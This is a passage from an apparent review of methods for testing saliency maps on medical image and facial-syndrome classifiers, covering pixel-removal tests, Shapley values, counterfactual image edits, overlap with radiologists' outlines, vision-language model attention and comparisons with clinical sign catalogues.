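Rong and colleagues compared eight saliency methods by removing either the pixels each method marked as most important or those it marked as least important first. When they filled the removed pixels with a fixed colour, the two versions of the test ranked the methods in unrelated orders, with a rank correlation of −0.01. Linear filling raised the correlation to 0.61. It also made retraining largely unnecessary, since tests with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first.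 Skipping retraining cut computing time by more than 99%.

A study of facial regions can avoid much of the leak by covering the same region in every photograph, as Feighelstein and colleagues did when they retrained their networks on cats with one region hidden. The mask should also have the same shape each time, because one fitted closely to each mouth would preserve the outline of a drooping lip.

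ROAR and ROAD share another bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished saliency maps. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. The cause appears to be the shape of the missing area, because a compact hole destroys more of the picture than scattered missing pixels do, wherever the hole lies. On photographs of birds, retrained networks were right 71% of the time when half the pixels were missing at random, but only 28% when the missing half was a single randomly placed rectangle.

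Blurring gave inconclusive results for Grad-CAM, perhaps because its maps are already smooth. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM did slightly better on ROAR than a more detailed method, and that smoothing the detailed maps removed the difference. Grad-CAM's good scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence of faithfulness.

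Song and colleagues also prove that a worse explanation can get a better ROAR score. In their example, each picture has two pixels, and only the first contains information about the label. One map correctly marks whichever pixel each model relies on, while another marks the first pixel regardless of the model. The second map scores better because removing the first pixel always removes the information about the label. Retraining shows where a set of photographs holds information about the disease, but the original network may have used something else.

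### One breast-scan network, four ways of removing patches

Poolpol and colleagues tested how much the method of removing patches matters. They used 1,022 single-breast MRI samples from the public ODELIA challenge dataset, each labeled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They split them into 792 samples for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing, keeping each patient's scans in the same set.

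The network was a vision transformer that processes a scan slice by slice and then combines the slices. It classified 57% of the test samples correctly. It separated malignant cases from the others fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

The researchers compared seven saliency methods. Two of them, Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout, use only the transformer's attention weights, which set how much each patch draws on the others. Grad-SAM, GMAR and Gradient Attention Rollout combine these weights with gradients. The other two are Grad-CAM and HiResCAM.

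For each map they removed patches in steps of 5%, hottest first, in four ways. They painted patches black or white, using values far outside the range of real scans, or filled them with the darkest value in the same scan. The fourth way was attention masking, which stops the transformer from using a patch at all, so that nothing has to take its place. These are the deletion scores, where lower is better:

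| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM's ranking was barely better than a random order when tested with black patches, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The same maps from the same network were far better than random when tested with attention masking. Black patches seem to have ruined the prediction wherever they were placed. A three-class network that gave every damaged scan the same answer would score about 0.33, and all the black-patch scores are close to that.

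The top-ranked method also depended on the measure. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied on deletion. Grad-CAM had the better insertion score, 0.637 against 0.621, but Gradient Attention Rollout did better over the first 30% of patches, scoring 0.110 against Grad-CAM's 0.117. These differences are small compared with their uncertainty. The two methods' lead over HiResCAM is better supported, though Grad-CAM may have benefited because its more diffuse maps led to the removal of larger connected areas. Blurred maps benefit in the same way under ROAR.

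Attention-only methods give one map per scan, whatever the diagnosis, while Grad-CAM gives one for each class. To compare them fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the class-specific maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random, while Last-layer Attention scored 0.407. Most of Grad-CAM's advantage had come from using class-specific maps. Averaging the maps for "disease" and "healthy" could remove the same information from a ranking of facial regions.

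Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking for transformers, separate comparisons for maps that do and do not depend on the class, and a quantitative test before anyone interprets a map clinically. In their example of a malignant case, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, yet the methods' scores differed widely, so checking that a map highlighted the lesion could not replace the test. They studied one network on one task, and they argue that its moderate accuracy does not matter because a map should be faithful to whatever the network learned. That is right in principle, but when a network's confidence is already low, it has less room to fall, which makes good and bad maps harder to tell apart.

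### When two regions carry the same information

Even a perfect way of removing a region can give a misleading answer if another region can take its place. Suppose a network's output is 1 when either the eyes or the mouth look abnormal, and 0 otherwise. In a patient with both signs:

| Visible regions | Output |
|---|---|
| Eyes and mouth | 1 |
| Eyes only | 1 |
| Mouth only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

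Covering only the eyes or only the mouth does not change the output, so occlusion gives each region a score of zero. A reader of those scores would conclude that neither region matters, although covering both removes the output entirely.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by testing combinations. Start with every region covered and uncover them one at a time. Each region gets credit for the rise in output when it appears, and its Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders. If the eyes come first, they get 1 and the mouth gets 0. If the mouth comes first, the credit is reversed. Each therefore gets one half. For n regions, the formula is

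φᵣ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and r) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of regions that leaves out r, |S| is the number of regions in S, and v(S) is the output when only those regions are visible. With five regions, this takes 32 pictures per face, which is feasible for a whole test set. But many of these pictures show a mostly covered face, so the values depend heavily on what fills the covered regions.

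Networks that behave differently can also have the same Shapley values. Suppose another network's output is 1 only when both the eyes and the mouth look abnormal. Covering either region reduces the output to 0, so occlusion gives each a score of 1, but the Shapley values are again one half each. The two networks are very different clinically because only the first would recognise a patient with a single sign. Papers should report the outputs for single regions and pairs as well as the Shapley values.

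Some of this redundancy disappears when researchers measure the logit instead of the probability. Suppose that the logit is −3 for a face with no signs and that each sign adds 6. Covering one of two signs lowers the logit from 9 to 3, which is easy to detect, but lowers the probability only from 99.99% to 95.3%. Measuring the logit doesn't help if the network combines the signs earlier, for example in a channel that responds equally to either sign.

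Hooker and colleagues point out that even with retraining, accuracy may hold steady until every redundant feature is gone, so they remove features in stages and look for a sudden drop. Faces seem to contain such redundancy. In the study of pain in cats, the landmark model was only slightly less accurate with the eyes alone, or with the mouth and nose alone, than with the whole face.

### Changing age and expression

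Researchers can change a region's appearance instead of removing it, so that the picture remains a believable face. Age and expression are natural things to change because both alter how a genetic syndrome looks.

In *Neural Networks for Classification and Image Generation of Aging in Genetic Syndromes*, Duong, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on photographs of unaffected people and people with Williams syndrome, 22q11.2 deletion syndrome and other conditions. They made occlusion maps by moving a 20-pixel square across each test photograph, then averaged the maps of ten people for each syndrome and age group. For Williams syndrome, the eyes and mouth mattered at all ages, while the root of the nose mattered less in older people.

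Duong and colleagues conclude that the important features change with age, but their statistical test only weakly supports this. They shuffled the photographs between two age groups 100 times and compared the real difference between the groups' average maps with the shuffled differences. For infants and children with 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, the real difference was larger than just 43 of the 100 shuffled ones, as expected by chance. They still counted the groups as different, because their rule treated two groups as alike only if the real difference was among the smallest 5%. The usual rule treats groups as different only if the real difference is among the largest 5%.

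Duong and colleagues used a generative network to produce pictures of the same invented person at five ages, and adding these to the training set raised the average accuracy from 87.1% to 90.4%. They did not make a real patient look older to see whether the diagnosis changed, so their comparison of ages was between different people, who also differed in other ways, including expression. Clinical geneticists recognised Williams syndrome in 82.4% of the smiling faces but only 58.3% of the unsmiling ones.

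Some of the same researchers later changed expressions directly. In *Approximating facial expression effects on diagnostic accuracy via generative AI*, Patel, Othman and colleagues (2024) studied Williams and Angelman syndromes, which textbooks associate with a happy expression, and Noonan and 22q11.2 deletion syndromes, which they do not. A ResNet-50 trained on about 3,500 photographs recognised 92.3% of smiling faces with Williams syndrome and 83.3% of unsmiling ones. For Angelman syndrome, the figures were 83.2% and 69.4%. Smiling faces with Noonan syndrome were harder to recognise than unsmiling ones. But the smiling and unsmiling groups again contained different people, and the smiling patients might have had clearer signs of their syndrome.

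To compare each person with themselves, Patel and colleagues used a generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture of a face. They searched for the numbers that reproduced each real photograph, found how these numbers differ between smiling and unsmiling faces, and shifted them in that direction to change each person's smile. An existing generator trained on ordinary faces could not reliably reproduce people with these syndromes, so they trained a new one on both ordinary and syndromic faces. They compared every edited face with its unedited reconstruction, because both would contain any traces left by the generator.

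The test used eight faces for each syndrome. Adding a smile lowered the classifier's average probability for the correct syndrome in Noonan syndrome and in 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, where it fell from 0.94 to 0.85. Removing a smile lowered it from 0.73 to 0.60 in Angelman syndrome but left it at about 0.98 in Williams syndrome. The difference between smiling and unsmiling people with Williams syndrome in the real photographs may therefore have come from something other than the smile. Alternatively, the probabilities for these eight faces may have been too close to 1 to show an effect that the logits might have shown.

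Fifty-six clinical geneticists chose between the four syndromes and "unaffected" for 32 faces, half of them edited. Removing the smile in Williams syndrome had no detectable effect on the classifier, but it reduced the geneticists' accuracy the most, from 65.6% to 52.7%. Adding a smile in 22q11.2 deletion syndrome reduced their accuracy from 60.7% to 50.0%. The decreases for Angelman and Noonan syndromes were smaller and not statistically significant.

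A smile also raises the cheeks and narrows the eyes, so these results do not isolate the effect of the mouth. In a separate experiment, ten clinicians looked at the mouth for about as long whether or not the face smiled. Patel and colleagues infer that other facial features contribute to the change in accuracy. They may be right, but people can also look at the mouth for the same time and draw different conclusions from it.

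Testing one region requires an edit that leaves the others unchanged. *A latent diffusion approach to visual attribution in medical imaging* describes *STEEX*, a generator for street scenes that changes a chosen region while keeping the rest fixed. A fair ranking also needs edits of comparable size, for example in proportion to how much each feature varies between people. Otherwise, a large change to the mouth may change the output more than a slight change to the eyes, even if the network is more sensitive to the eyes.

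### Finding out what changed

Occlusion, like a heatmap, can show that the eyelids matter, but not which of their features matter. Edited pictures, usually called counterfactual images, can show both. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* defines them for retinal scans as realistic pictures with the smallest meaningful changes that alter a classifier's decision.

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, combined such edits with expert review. They trained a classifier, then a generator, StylEx, to reproduce the pictures while preserving the classifier's predictions. A program raised and lowered each of the generator's internal settings by a fixed multiple of its standard deviation and kept the settings that changed the prediction most. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists then examined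 the edited pictures, described each change and proposed reasons for it.

One of their classifiers used photographs of the outer eye to detect low levels of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Its prediction rose when the edits made the vessels on the white of the eye and inside the eyelids less prominent, which fits a sign doctors already know. It also rose when the edits made the eyeliner thicker. Heatmaps could highlight the eyelids for both features, but the edits made it possible to tell the medical feature from the cosmetic one. The panel suggested that the classifier had picked up eyeliner because low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age.

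Researchers can also use this method to look for new signs of disease. A classifier for poorly controlled diabetes responded to paler eyelid margins, which the panel tentatively linked to changes in the oil glands there. But the experts could not describe every change the generator made, and large edits sometimes made the pictures unrealistic. The generator also needs standardised photographs, so aligned faces against a plain background should suit it better than snapshots taken at different distances and angles.

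In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues applied a similar method to five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. For each picture, a generator produced one version that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Two dermatologists compared thousands of these pairs without knowing which version was which, and described in their own words every difference they noticed.

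The most frequent difference was the darkness of the lesion, which dermatologists also use. But the classifiers also responded to hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and how pink the whole picture was. DeGrave and colleagues checked the effect of pinkness by shifting the colour of 20,260 pictures without the generator. A pinker tint shifted one classifier's answers towards benign and another's towards malignant, as the edited pairs had suggested. A heatmap would probably miss this, because it highlights locations and a tint covers the whole picture.

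A change too slight for the dermatologists to see can still change the model's output, so how often they noticed a feature only roughly indicates its importance. Newer image generators may make such edits more realistic. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) uses diffusion models, which build a picture by gradually removing noise, to explain classifiers of tissue images.

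All these tests check which features the model uses, and those features may not be signs of disease. The classifier for low haemoglobin responded to eyeliner, so a map that highlighted eyeliner would be faithful and would pass a test that removed the make-up, but eyeliner does not indicate anaemia. If making a healthy face slightly bluer raised the predicted probability of stroke, that would show that the network in the stroke study uses the colour, but not that stroke makes faces bluer.

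## How well saliency maps find lesions whose place is known

On many scans, a radiologist can outline the lesion, and researchers can then check whether the saliency map highlights the area inside the outline. Photographs of faces rarely allow this test. Noonan syndrome, for example, may affect the whole face, so nobody can outline it. Agreement with an outline measures plausibility, not faithfulness, but a poor score still needs an explanation.

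### Overlap and chance

To compare a map with an outline, researchers usually keep the pixels above some cut-off and calculate the intersection over union (IoU). This is the area that the hot pixels M and the lesion L share, divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|.

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 when the two areas coincide and 0 when they don't touch. The pointing game is less strict, and counts a hit whenever the hottest pixel lies inside the outline. The hit rate is the share of images with a hit. The two measures can disagree. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) shows an X-ray with fluid around the lung where the IoU was only 0.078 but the hottest pixel was a hit.

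A useless map scores above zero on both. Suppose the hot area and the lesion each cover a share p of the image and have nothing to do with each other. On average the hot area covers a share p of the lesion, so the two have p × p of the image in common. Together they cover p + p − p². The IoU expected by chance is therefore

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p).

At p = 0.2, the IoU is 0.2/1.8, or 0.11, and the hottest pixel falls on the lesion 20% of the time. At p = 0.4, the IoU is 0.25. For compact shapes the true average is somewhat higher, because a few images with nearly complete overlap raise it more than the misses lower it.

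A value of 0.2 is realistic. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) found that the median reference outline in Saporta and colleagues' dataset covered 19.4% of the X-ray.

A difference in size also limits the IoU. If the hot area is three times as large as the lesion, the IoU cannot exceed one third, even when the lesion lies entirely inside the hot area.

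### Grad-CAM against radiologists

Saporta and colleagues compared seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. They tested them on ten findings from CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, using an ensemble of 30 networks for each combination of method and architecture. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others outlined the same findings separately to measure how closely two groups of experts agree.

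Grad-CAM with a DenseNet-121 generally located the findings best, but it was still clearly worse than the second group of radiologists. The July 2022 version of the study gives these figures:

| Measure | Grad-CAM's average shortfall | Findings where Grad-CAM was significantly worse | Findings where it was significantly better | Shortfall for lung lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 26.6% | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 76.2% |
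| Hit rate | 29.4% | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 65.9% |

The comparison covers only X-rays on which the networks had correctly detected the finding, so missed diagnoses do not explain the gap. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared several times on one X-ray. The networks detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, but the hottest pixel on the saliency map lay on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Grad-CAM located findings more accurately when the networks were more confident.

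The two findings where Grad-CAM had the better IoU were atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid). Outline size may partly explain this. Qiu found that the second group of radiologists drew tighter outlines than the first, with a median of 68% of the first group's area, and a broad highlighted area can match a generous outline better than a tight outline does.

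Saliency maps also have difficulty locating small lesions in three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 saliency maps from a ResNet without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to its core.

Some results are better. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an average IoU of 0.72 and a hit rate of 91% for Grad-CAM on 912 images. Chance cannot explain this, since two unrelated areas would each have to cover about 84% of the picture to reach 0.72. An IoU of 0.72 on any one image also requires the hot area to be between 0.72 and 1.39 times the size of the lesion. Grad-CAM's coarse grid can match the lesion's size that closely only if the lesion spans several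 cells. The few misses were typically nodules under 3 millimetres across, or faint ones near the edge of the lung.

### Moving the box

Random placement is too easy a standard because lesions do not occur at random. An enlarged heart, for example, always appears in the heart's usual position. Qiu therefore drew a box around the largest hot area of each map and compared it with boxes of the same size that were shifted, placed at random, or fixed at the centre of the image. A box counted as a success if it overlapped the radiologist's box by at least a tenth, and the map had to beat the best of the alternatives.

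The first test used 984 boxes marking eight findings in ChestX-ray14, another public collection. By one measure of overlap, a fixed box was enough to locate every enlarged heart. Grad-CAM did significantly better than the moved boxes on only two to four of the other seven findings, depending on the network and the measure. On the outlines from Saporta and colleagues, Grad-CAM did significantly better on two of eight findings by one measure and three of ten by IoU.

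Radiologists do better on this test, so it can be passed. Qiu treated the second group's outlines as guesses at the first group's, and the radiologists beat the moved boxes by IoU on seven of eight findings. When Qiu swapped the two groups, the radiologists won on only four of eight. The first group's larger outlines were now the guesses, and a large box overlaps its target fairly often even after it is moved.

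A saliency map that scores low can still contain information about position. Grad-CAM succeeded on only 13% of nodules in ChestX-ray14, but in each of three training runs the map and the moved box gave different results on seven to ten nodules, and the map was right every time. For the heart, fixed boxes had a perfect score but contained no information about the individual patient.

The cut-off also affects the size of the box. Qiu's networks ended in pooling and one linear layer, so CAM and Grad-CAM should give the same last-layer map, except that Grad-CAM drops the negative values. Yet with a cut-off halfway up each map's range, the median CAM box was 5.9 times as large as the radiologist's, and the median Grad-CAM box was 2.8 times as large. CAM's boxes were probably larger because its range includes the negative values, which lowers the halfway point.

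With the DenseNet-121, CAM found 52.7% of the lesions at that cut-off and Grad-CAM found 56.9%. Raising CAM's cut-off to 70% of its range increased its share to 58.8%, above Grad-CAM's. However, the same change halved CAM's success rate when Qiu required an IoU of at least 0.5. Rankings of saliency methods by overlap may therefore partly reflect the choice of cut-off.

### Four tests of trustworthiness

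In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested how well saliency maps locate abnormalities, and whether the maps depend on training and are stable. They trained networks to detect pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) on 10,675 X-rays and pneumonia on 14,863, and applied eight saliency methods.

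- **Localisation.** They treated the heat at each pixel as a prediction that the pixel belongs to the lesion, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of hot pixels inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outline that is hot. The curve covers every cut-off, so nobody has to choose one.
- **Weight randomisation.** After they had randomised the whole network, the new map had to differ from the original at least as much as the maps of two different X-rays do.
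- **Repeatability.** Two networks of the same architecture, trained separately, had to give maps with a structural similarity above 0.5, where 1 means identical.
- **Reproducibility.** The maps from two different architectures had to meet the same standard.

They also set a low and a high standard for localisation. The low standard was the average of all the outlines in the training and validation sets, which is the same image for every patient. The high standard was a network trained on the outlines.

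| Localisation score | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of the eight methods | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best of the eight methods (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on outlines | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average outline marks the usual place of a lesion and is the same for every patient. Only XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions of the image, located lesions better than this outline. Grad-CAM was statistically indistinguishable from the outline for pneumothorax and worse for pneumonia.

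XRAI, the method that found the lesions best, failed the weight test on both collections, so its maps did not clearly depend on training. Grad-CAM passed the weight test on both collections. It passed the repeatability and reproducibility tests for pneumonia but failed both for pneumothorax.

No method passed all four tests. The 0.5 standard is somewhat arbitrary, and structural similarity tends to give higher scores to smooth blobs, so the stability results deserve less weight than the comparison with the average outline. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024) applied four criteria to X-rays of the arm and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

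Arun and colleagues recommend training a network specifically to locate lesions when that is the goal. This is sensible, but such a network cannot show what a separate classifier relied on.

### Vision-language models

Newer medical systems are often vision-language models, which take an X-ray and a written question and reply in words. Developers present heatmaps with these models too, often drawn from their attention weights. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, July 2026) tested such maps in three ways.

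They examined the medical model MedGemma-4B in its original form and in two versions they had fine-tuned to answer reworded questions more consistently. They also examined LLaVA-RAD and CheXagent, which specialise in chest X-rays, and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL. Their controls were Grad-CAM maps from two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-50.

One test on 637 X-rays compared the attention inside the radiologist's box with the attention inside decoy boxes. For the original MedGemma, the radiologist's box had the lowest score, 0.037, compared with 0.042 for a shifted box, 0.048 for a box of random size and 0.052 for a random box far away. The pattern was the same for the fine-tuned versions and for other choices of layer.

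On 643 cases with radiologists' outlines, no map from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its heat inside the outlines. The hit rate of raw attention ranged from zero for Qwen3-VL to 42.9% for the most heavily fine-tuned version of MedGemma. Both classifiers scored significantly better with their real maps than with shuffled ones.

However, the controls' own scores were not high. DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps had a hit rate of 37.5% and placed 20.9% of their heat inside the outline, no better than the best MedGemma maps. DenseNet's hit rate was 12.5 percentage points above that of the shuffled maps, while one MedGemma version gained 17.1 points when Sadanandan and Behzadan weighted its attention by gradients. Scores against the outlines alone don't distinguish the classifiers' maps from the best vision-language maps.

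**Covering patches.** They covered each patch of the X-ray with grey in turn, 256 patches for most models, and recorded how far the model's margin in favour of its answer fell. They then correlated this map of effects with the attention map:

| Model | Rank correlation between attention and effect of covering |
|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 |
| MedGemma, a few layers fine-tuned | −0.050 |
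| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 |

LLaVA-RAD's positive value means little, because the model gave the same answer 99.1% of the time without any image. Covering patches hardly affected its output, so there was almost no effect for the attention map to correlate with. For MedGemma, two other attention-based methods and Integrated Gradients also correlated negatively with the effect of covering.

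The negative correlations may not hold generally. On a second collection, the correlations for MedGemma were slightly positive, between 0.05 and 0.06. It is safer to conclude that attention has no useful relation to the effect of covering parts of the image than that it systematically marks the wrong places.

CheXagent provides no suitable attention map, so Sadanandan and Behzadan compared the effect of covering the area in the radiologist's box with the effect of covering a random area of the same size. The two effects did not clearly differ in the first collection of X-rays, but they differed greatly in the second. The same model may rely on the right place in one hospital's X-rays but not in another's.

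Every vision-language model failed at least one test, while Sadanandan and Behzadan report that both classifiers passed all three. The classifiers' success on the third test was modest. When the researchers restored pixels in the order ranked by DenseNet's Grad-CAM map, the insertion score was 0.690, against 0.666 for a random order. Qiu made a more direct comparison using separately trained classifiers, and found that Grad-CAM's correlation with the effect of covering patches was 0.20 for a DenseNet-121 and 0.14 for a ResNet-50. Both correlations are weak, as was the 0.254 that Selvaraju and colleagues found for everyday objects.

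### A bad map, or a model that uses something else

Heat outside the lesion may mean that the map misrepresents the model or that the model relies on something other than the lesion. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which implies a pneumothorax, though much of the tube may lie outside the pneumothorax's outline. A map that correctly showed a network relying on the tube would therefore get a low score.

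Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a ResNet-50 to tell three types of brain tumour apart on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. It classified 94.9% of the pituitary tumours correctly, but Grad-CAM's hottest pixel lay inside the tumour in only 7.1% of cases. Grad-CAM's cells may be too large, as they were for the pituitary tumours that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues studied. The model may also have relied on information outside the tumour, since earlier research on this collection had shown that the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice, among other things, help predict the tumour type.

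Occlusion can separate the two explanations. Researchers cover the lesion, then a hot area of the same size outside it, and compare both effects with those of equal patches elsewhere:

| Effect of covering the lesion | Effect of covering the hot area outside | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | The map is wrong, and the model uses the lesion |
| Small | Large | The map is right, and the model uses something else |
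| Large | Large | The model uses both, and the map shows only part of this |
| Small | Small | Either area can replace the other, or the evidence lies elsewhere |

In the last case, covering both areas at once shows whether they carry the same information.

In the audit of vision-language models, for example, the area inside the radiologist's box accounted for 14.8% of the total effect of covering patches in the original MedGemma, but received only 8.7% of the attention. The map understated how much the model depended on the lesion, so the map was at least partly at fault. In Qwen3-VL, by contrast, the box received 19.8% of the attention but accounted for only 3.1% of the effect, so a radiologist who trusted the map would have overestimated how much the model used the lesion.

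Comparison with equal patches elsewhere is essential, as Akter and colleagues' figures show. When they deleted the hottest pixels first, the network's probability for pituitary tumours fell sharply, giving an excellent deletion score of 0.07. But restoring the hottest pixels first gave a poor insertion score of 0.43. For meningiomas, both scores were high, at 0.69 for deletion and 0.96 for insertion. The simplest explanation is that the network called most damaged scans meningiomas, whichever pixels were missing.

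A map that overlaps the tumour more does not necessarily give a better picture of what the network relies on. Akter and colleagues also trained networks to give consistent Grad-CAM maps when an image was flipped or cropped. The overall hit rate rose from 27.2% to 36.0%, and the share of heat inside the tumour from 11.2% to 18.0%. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third test, which removed whole regions, showed no change.

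Qiu's own method, PACE, is a clearer case. It multiplies the CAM map by a second map of patches that look unusual compared with 1,000 other X-rays. The second map comes from a network trained without diagnoses. PACE found 63.6% of the lesions in ChestX-ray14 and Grad-CAM found 56.9%, but this advantage disappeared when Qiu drew the boxes by other rules. PACE correlated less with the effect of covering patches than Grad-CAM did (0.15 against 0.20), which is unsurprising because the second map doesn't depend on the classifier.

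### What carries over to faces

Grad-CAM's grid is as coarse for faces as it is for scans, so it will probably miss small signs on a face as it misses small lesions on a scan. A drooping eyelid or a thin upper lip is closer in size to a nodule or a tube than to a large area of pneumonia. If a ranking puts the eyelids last, the coarse grid may be the reason.

Chance baselines matter even more for faces. If the nose covers 10% of each photograph and contains the hottest pixel in 30% of photographs, that is three times the rate expected from random placement. But the nose is in the same place in every aligned photograph, like the heart in a chest X-ray, so a map that always highlighted the centre would hit it nearly every time. For the same reason, swapping maps between patients would hardly change the score. This control is informative for scans but has little power for the eyes, nose and mouth.

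Comparing saliency maps with marked lesions would work as a test for conditions whose position varies from person to person, such as acne, patches of rosacea or a skin tumour. Zeng and colleagues propose such a test, comparing acne maps with dermatologists' outlines. The maps should have to match each patient's outline better than the average outline of the other patients does, since acne tends to appear on the cheeks and forehead anyway.

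The percentages from radiology depend on the size of the lesions, the cut-off and the network, so they cannot serve as error rates for a ranking of facial regions. Researchers also cannot repeat the whole test for most syndromes. Widely spaced eyes or a long face have no boundary to outline, so there is no way to tell whether heat between the eyes is a hit or a miss. For such conditions, researchers can compare the map only with a list of known signs or with where clinicians look, and neither marks the location of the disease the way an outline on a scan does.

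## Comparing the ranking with clinical signs and clinicians' gaze

Doctors have catalogued the facial signs of many genetic syndromes. Comparing a region ranking with that catalogue, or with where doctors look in the same photograph, measures the ranking's plausibility, not its faithfulness.

### The Human Phenotype Ontology

The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) is a standard vocabulary for the abnormalities that occur in human disease. Its curators also link each disease to the terms for its signs. *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2024* (Gargano, Matentzoglu and colleagues, 2023) reports that they have done this for over 8,100 rare diseases, and that almost all diagnostic software in clinical genetics uses the vocabulary.

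The terms form a tree that runs from general to specific, so a program can work out which region a sign belongs to. For example, in some people the outer part of the lower eyelid turns outwards. Helmholtz Munich's *Eversion of lateral third of lower eyelids*, a page in a database of symptoms, places this sign under outward-turning eyelids, then under the eyelid, the area around the eye, the face and the head. A program can look up a syndrome, follow each of its signs up the tree and count the signs in each region, which gives an expected order of regions without a neural network.

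Kabuki syndrome, a rare condition that also affects growth and learning, is a clear case. GeneReviews' *Kabuki Syndrome*, a reference article for clinicians, lists four typical features of the face:

- long eye openings, with the outer part of the lower lid turned outwards
- broad, highly arched eyebrows that are sparse or notched at the outer end
- a short columella, the strip of skin between the nostrils, with a depressed nasal tip
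- large, prominent or cupped ears

Two of the four features involve the eyes, one involves the nose and none involve the mouth, so a ranking based on these features would put the eyes first.

Some signs, such as a long or triangular face, do not correspond to any one facial region. HPO terms usually record whether a sign is present, not how marked it is. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *FaceKit* that examiners with different experience may apply the same term differently.

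### Sign counts on 171 faces

Sümer and colleagues made the most detailed comparison between saliency maps and HPO terms. They collected 3,547 photographs of people with one of 11 syndromes and of 228 unaffected people from websites and medical papers. In cross-validation, their ResNet-50 networks correctly classified 81.8% of the photographs.

The researchers kept 171 photographs out of training, with 33 to 36 for each of five syndromes: 22q11.2 deletion, Angelman, Kabuki, Noonan and Williams. The networks classified 90.2% of these photographs correctly. Three clinicians independently recorded whether each of 50 signs was present in each photograph. The comparison used only the 29 signs that concern the eyes (15), nose (5) or mouth (9). It left out the other 21, which concern the ears, forehead, hair, chin or overall appearance.

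For each photograph, the researchers added up the clinicians' marks in a region and compared the total with the region score, the mean heat there. They did this for 15 variants of saliency maps and averaged the rank correlations over five networks. These are some of the results:

| Method | Eyes | Nose | Mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
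| DeepLIFT | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Occlusion | 0.11 | −0.15 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| DeconvNet | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.41 |

DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference image. DeconvNet sends the output backwards through the network and drops negative values on the way.

Grad-CAM had the highest correlation in all three regions. Its lead at the mouth is negligible, because its correlation there had a standard deviation of 0.14 across the five networks. At the nose, the standard deviation was 0.22, almost as large as the correlation. Sümer and colleagues suggest that signs such as a prominent nasal bridge are hard to judge from the front.

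The result for the eyes depends heavily on the method. No method other than the two Grad-CAM variants gave a correlation above 0.16. If the networks relied more on the eyes of people with more eye signs, covering parts of the eyes should have changed the output more for those people's photographs, but the correlation for occlusion was only 0.11. Occlusion tests the output most directly, and it does not support Grad-CAM's result for the eyes. This does not prove Grad-CAM wrong, because the covering patch was 15 pixels wide, much smaller than an eye, and no small patch can hide that two eyes are far apart.

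### What the correlation leaves open

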